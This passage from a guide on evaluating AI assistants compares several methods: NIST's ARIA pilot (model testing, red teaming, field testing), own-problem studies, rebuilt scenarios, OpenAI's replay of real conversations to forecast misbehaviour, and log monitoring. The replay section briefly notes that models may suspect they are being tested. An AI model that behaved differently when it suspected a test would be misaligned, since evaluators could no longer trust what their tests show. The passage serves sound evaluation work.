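*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that applied several methods to the same scenarios. Five organisations submitted seven applications. The three scenarios were discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal around someone's diet, and planning a trip.

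In *model testing*, NIST sent each application a fixed list of prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by revealing the end of a series. In *field testing*, people used it normally for the task. NIST describes the field testing conditions as "pseudo-real world", which is fair because people were still using the application as part of a test.

The field testers' instructions, reproduced in NIST (2025), give testers much more freedom than a LearnLM scenario does. Testers planned a meal to suit their own diet or a trip to suit their own tastes, and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed. Before each scenario, they had a "Free Play" session on any topic they liked. Evaluators could copy this arrangement with little extra effort, because the same people provide both the free conversations and the scenario conversations.

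The pilot's example results show why one method may not be enough. Higher scores mean more risk, up to a maximum of 10.

| | Application A, trips | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | **6.30** |
| Red teaming | **2.88** | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | **4.29** | 2.80 |

Each method gave the highest score for one application. Model testing alone would have made the trip planner look almost free of risk. For the meal planner, model testing gave a much higher score than field testing, perhaps because the fixed prompts included requests few people would make, such as for hot dogs "the more raw, the better". NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each covers a different application and task. The rows aren't fully comparable either, because only red teaming and field testing included the testers' own opinions.

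### People who bring their own problem

Some designs combine part of the control of a scenario with part of the realism of a field trial. In an *own-problem design*, participants bring a question of their own and put it to both systems in random order. The topic and the user stay the same, as in a matched pair, but the participant knows all the facts and cares about the answer.

The main difficulty is that the first conversation may solve the participant's problem. A tenant who has just learned from one system how to recover a deposit has little reason to ask the other, and would already know the answer if they did. It helps if participants ask both systems before acting on either answer. The evaluator can also compare first conversations separately, and ask participants two weeks later which system's advice they followed and whether it worked.

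Brodeur and colleagues came close to this design, since each patient took a real complaint to AMIE and then to a clinician. But AMIE always went first and the clinician received its transcript, so the two attempts at the same problem weren't independent.

Participants who bring their own problems to a study can agree to it in advance, which makes consent simpler than with logs. They need to know that two companies may receive their details and that judges will read them. Anyone else they mention, such as a landlord or flatmate, hasn't agreed to anything, so participants should leave out names. Bad advice can also do harm. In the AMIE study, the supervising physician spoke to each patient straight after the chat to correct any errors, and a study about evictions would need a housing adviser to do the same.

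### Scenarios rebuilt from real conversations

When evaluators turn a logged conversation into a scenario, they should keep the user's goal, the wording of the first message and the order in which the facts came out, but change the identifying details.

These changes can alter the right answer. If the broadband customer had cancelled on 2 April instead of 20 March, the package would have run until the end of May and the refund would be £18 instead of £36. An expert should therefore solve the rebuilt scenario again before anyone plays it.

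Removing names may not be enough to protect the original user, because an unusual combination of facts can identify someone. Merging two similar conversations reduces the risk, and so does asking permission to use a distinctive one. In the AMIE study, a hospital employee removed identifying information from every transcript by hand, and another member of the team checked the result before Google received it. A rebuilt scenario needs at least as much care if dozens of players will read it.

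### Replaying real conversations with a new model

*Replay* uses the real user's words instead of a player. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses it to forecast a new model's misbehaviour. OpenAI picks messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes everything after each one, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check how accurate the forecasts were.

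The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted it in seven. Models suspected a test about as rarely in replay as in real use, so replay avoids a weakness of staged conversations.

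The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous release. One fault appeared 35.2 times per 100,000 turns in real use, 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the live service, and much less from changes in what users asked.

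Like any test with a fixed history, replay can't show where a new system would have led the conversation. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in forecasting misbehaviour when they simulated several turns. But an evaluator choosing between tutors would still need conversations in which the student can respond.

OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data for improving models. It removed identifying information automatically, left out temporary chats and business accounts, and published only totals. These limits protect users but also affect the forecasts, because people with sensitive questions may be the most likely to opt out. An evaluator who replays customers' messages through another company's model also discloses those messages to that company, and the customers may never have agreed to that.

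Outsiders can use public conversations instead. OpenAI replayed roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations with five of its models. Williams and colleagues describe the resulting predictions as weaker but still informative. People who volunteered their chats may have held back sensitive ones, and many of the conversations are several years old.

### A decision procedure

The choice of methods depends mostly on where the outcome can be seen and how much harm a mistake could do. An evaluator can work through six steps.

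1. Write down the decision and the result that would change it. If no plausible result would, there is no reason to run the evaluation.
2. Check the list of uses. Logs are the best source for a system already in service. For a new one, hold free conversations with likely users until they stop producing new uses. If 30 in a row add nothing, the missing uses probably make up less than 10% of conversations.
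3. Decide where the outcome appears. A transcript can show whether an assistant followed the refund policy. Only a later test or a follow-up can show whether a student learned something or a tenant kept their home.
4. Estimate the cost of a failure. If it is high, the system should meet a minimum standard on scenarios before any real user sees it, and the first users should have supervision.
5. Work out how many conversations each method would need. Rare cases favour scenarios. Common outcomes favour a live trial if there is enough traffic.
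6. Before each stage, set the results that would stop the process and those that would allow the next stage to begin.

### Choosing between two versions

Suppose the broadband company is deciding whether to release an updated version of its assistant. Mistakes about bills are annoying but easy to fix, and the company has plenty of customers.

The company can start with cheap automated tests, which only need to rule out a clearly worse version. Gan and colleagues could rank voice models fairly well this way, but people who talked to the models complained of long-winded replies and robotic speech, which the benchmarks didn't emphasise. Next, the company should run both versions through replay, instead of comparing the new version's replies with the old version's logged ones, so that any fault in the test environment affects both.

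Matched scenarios then show how each version handles a whole dispute. They also cover customers whom a short trial would probably miss, such as someone whose medical alarm depends on the broadband line. If the new version gives that customer dangerous advice, the company should stop there, regardless of the version's average score.

If the new version passes, the company can assign customers to the two versions at random. With 60% of disputes currently resolved, it would need about 1,470 customers on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. At 500 billing chats a day, the trial would take six days, plus two weeks to see who contacts the company again. If one customer in 5,000 has a medical alarm, the trial would probably include no customers with one.

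With this much traffic, the company should use the live trial to decide which version is better for ordinary disputes, and it can keep its scenarios mainly for rare and serious ones. A company with ten chats a day would need most of a year to run the same trial, so it would have to rely on scenarios. Either way, customers should be able to reach a person, and the privacy notice should cover the use of their chats for testing.

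### Approving a sensitive use

A housing charity might want an assistant to advise tenants facing eviction without a lawyer checking every reply. The charity needs a maximum acceptable rate for each serious error, such as giving the wrong court deadline, because the better of two systems could still be dangerous.

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the charity needs 299 conversations without a failure. These conversations should cover many different situations. NIST's pilot suggests adding red teaming. In its examples, the overall risk score was always the highest of the three methods' scores. The charity could similarly require a pass on each kind of test.

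The assistant can then advise real tenants under supervision. Lawyers could approve each message before it is sent, as the tutors did with LearnLM, or watch live and step in, as the physicians did with AMIE. Approval protects tenants better, but when a lawyer changes a message, the charity can't see how the tenant would have responded to the original. Watching keeps the conversation intact, but a wrong deadline may reach the tenant before the lawyer can react. The charity could begin with approval, keep every original draft for judges to assess, and move to watching once serious errors in the drafts are rare enough. Afterwards, it should find out whether tenants met their deadlines.

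Tenants must be free to refuse without losing access to a lawyer, but their refusals will affect what the charity can conclude. More than half of the Boston clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of participants in the AMIE study were 50 or older, partly because taking part required a laptop or desktop computer. Approval should therefore name the groups of tenants who took part and the exact version of the system tested. The AMIE team switched to a faster model after 50 patients because of delays, and a similar change after approval would call for new tests.

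According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the evaluation plan for NIST's pilot stresses that ARIA isn't a certification programme. ARIA can help measure risks, but the charity still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Monitoring a system in use

Once an assistant is in service, logs are the main source of evidence. The broadband company could have judges check a random 1,000 billing chats each month for refunds promised too early. If the true rate were 2%, most monthly estimates would fall between about 1% and 3%, so chance would be unlikely to explain a jump to 5%.

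The company would then need to know whether the assistant or the customers had changed. If it still has the earlier version, it can replay conversation openings from both months with each version. The figures below are invented.

| | March openings | June openings |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| June version | 2.5% | 5.0% |

The update accounts for about half a point of the rise, and differences in customers' opening messages account for the other 2.5 points. For example, a price increase might have brought in more customers asking for refunds. The company should use only customers' first messages for this check, because later messages in the June chats depend partly on what the June version had already said.

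To help prevent the fault from coming back, the company can then rebuild several of the failed chats as scenarios, add them to its bank and run the bank before every update. It should also look through chats that fit none of the known uses and hold occasional free conversations with new customers.

Chat logs don't show what happened to customers afterwards. To find out, the company can ask a sample of customers to answer a follow-up survey and let it link their answers to their chats. Ibrahim and colleagues point to research that did this by pairing an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of users about their emotional wellbeing. They also suggest that once experiments with people have linked a behaviour to a harm, evaluators can test for that behaviour cheaply. If customers who receive vague answers about refund dates turn out to be the ones who miss other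 payments, judges can look for vague dates in every monthly sample without repeating the survey.
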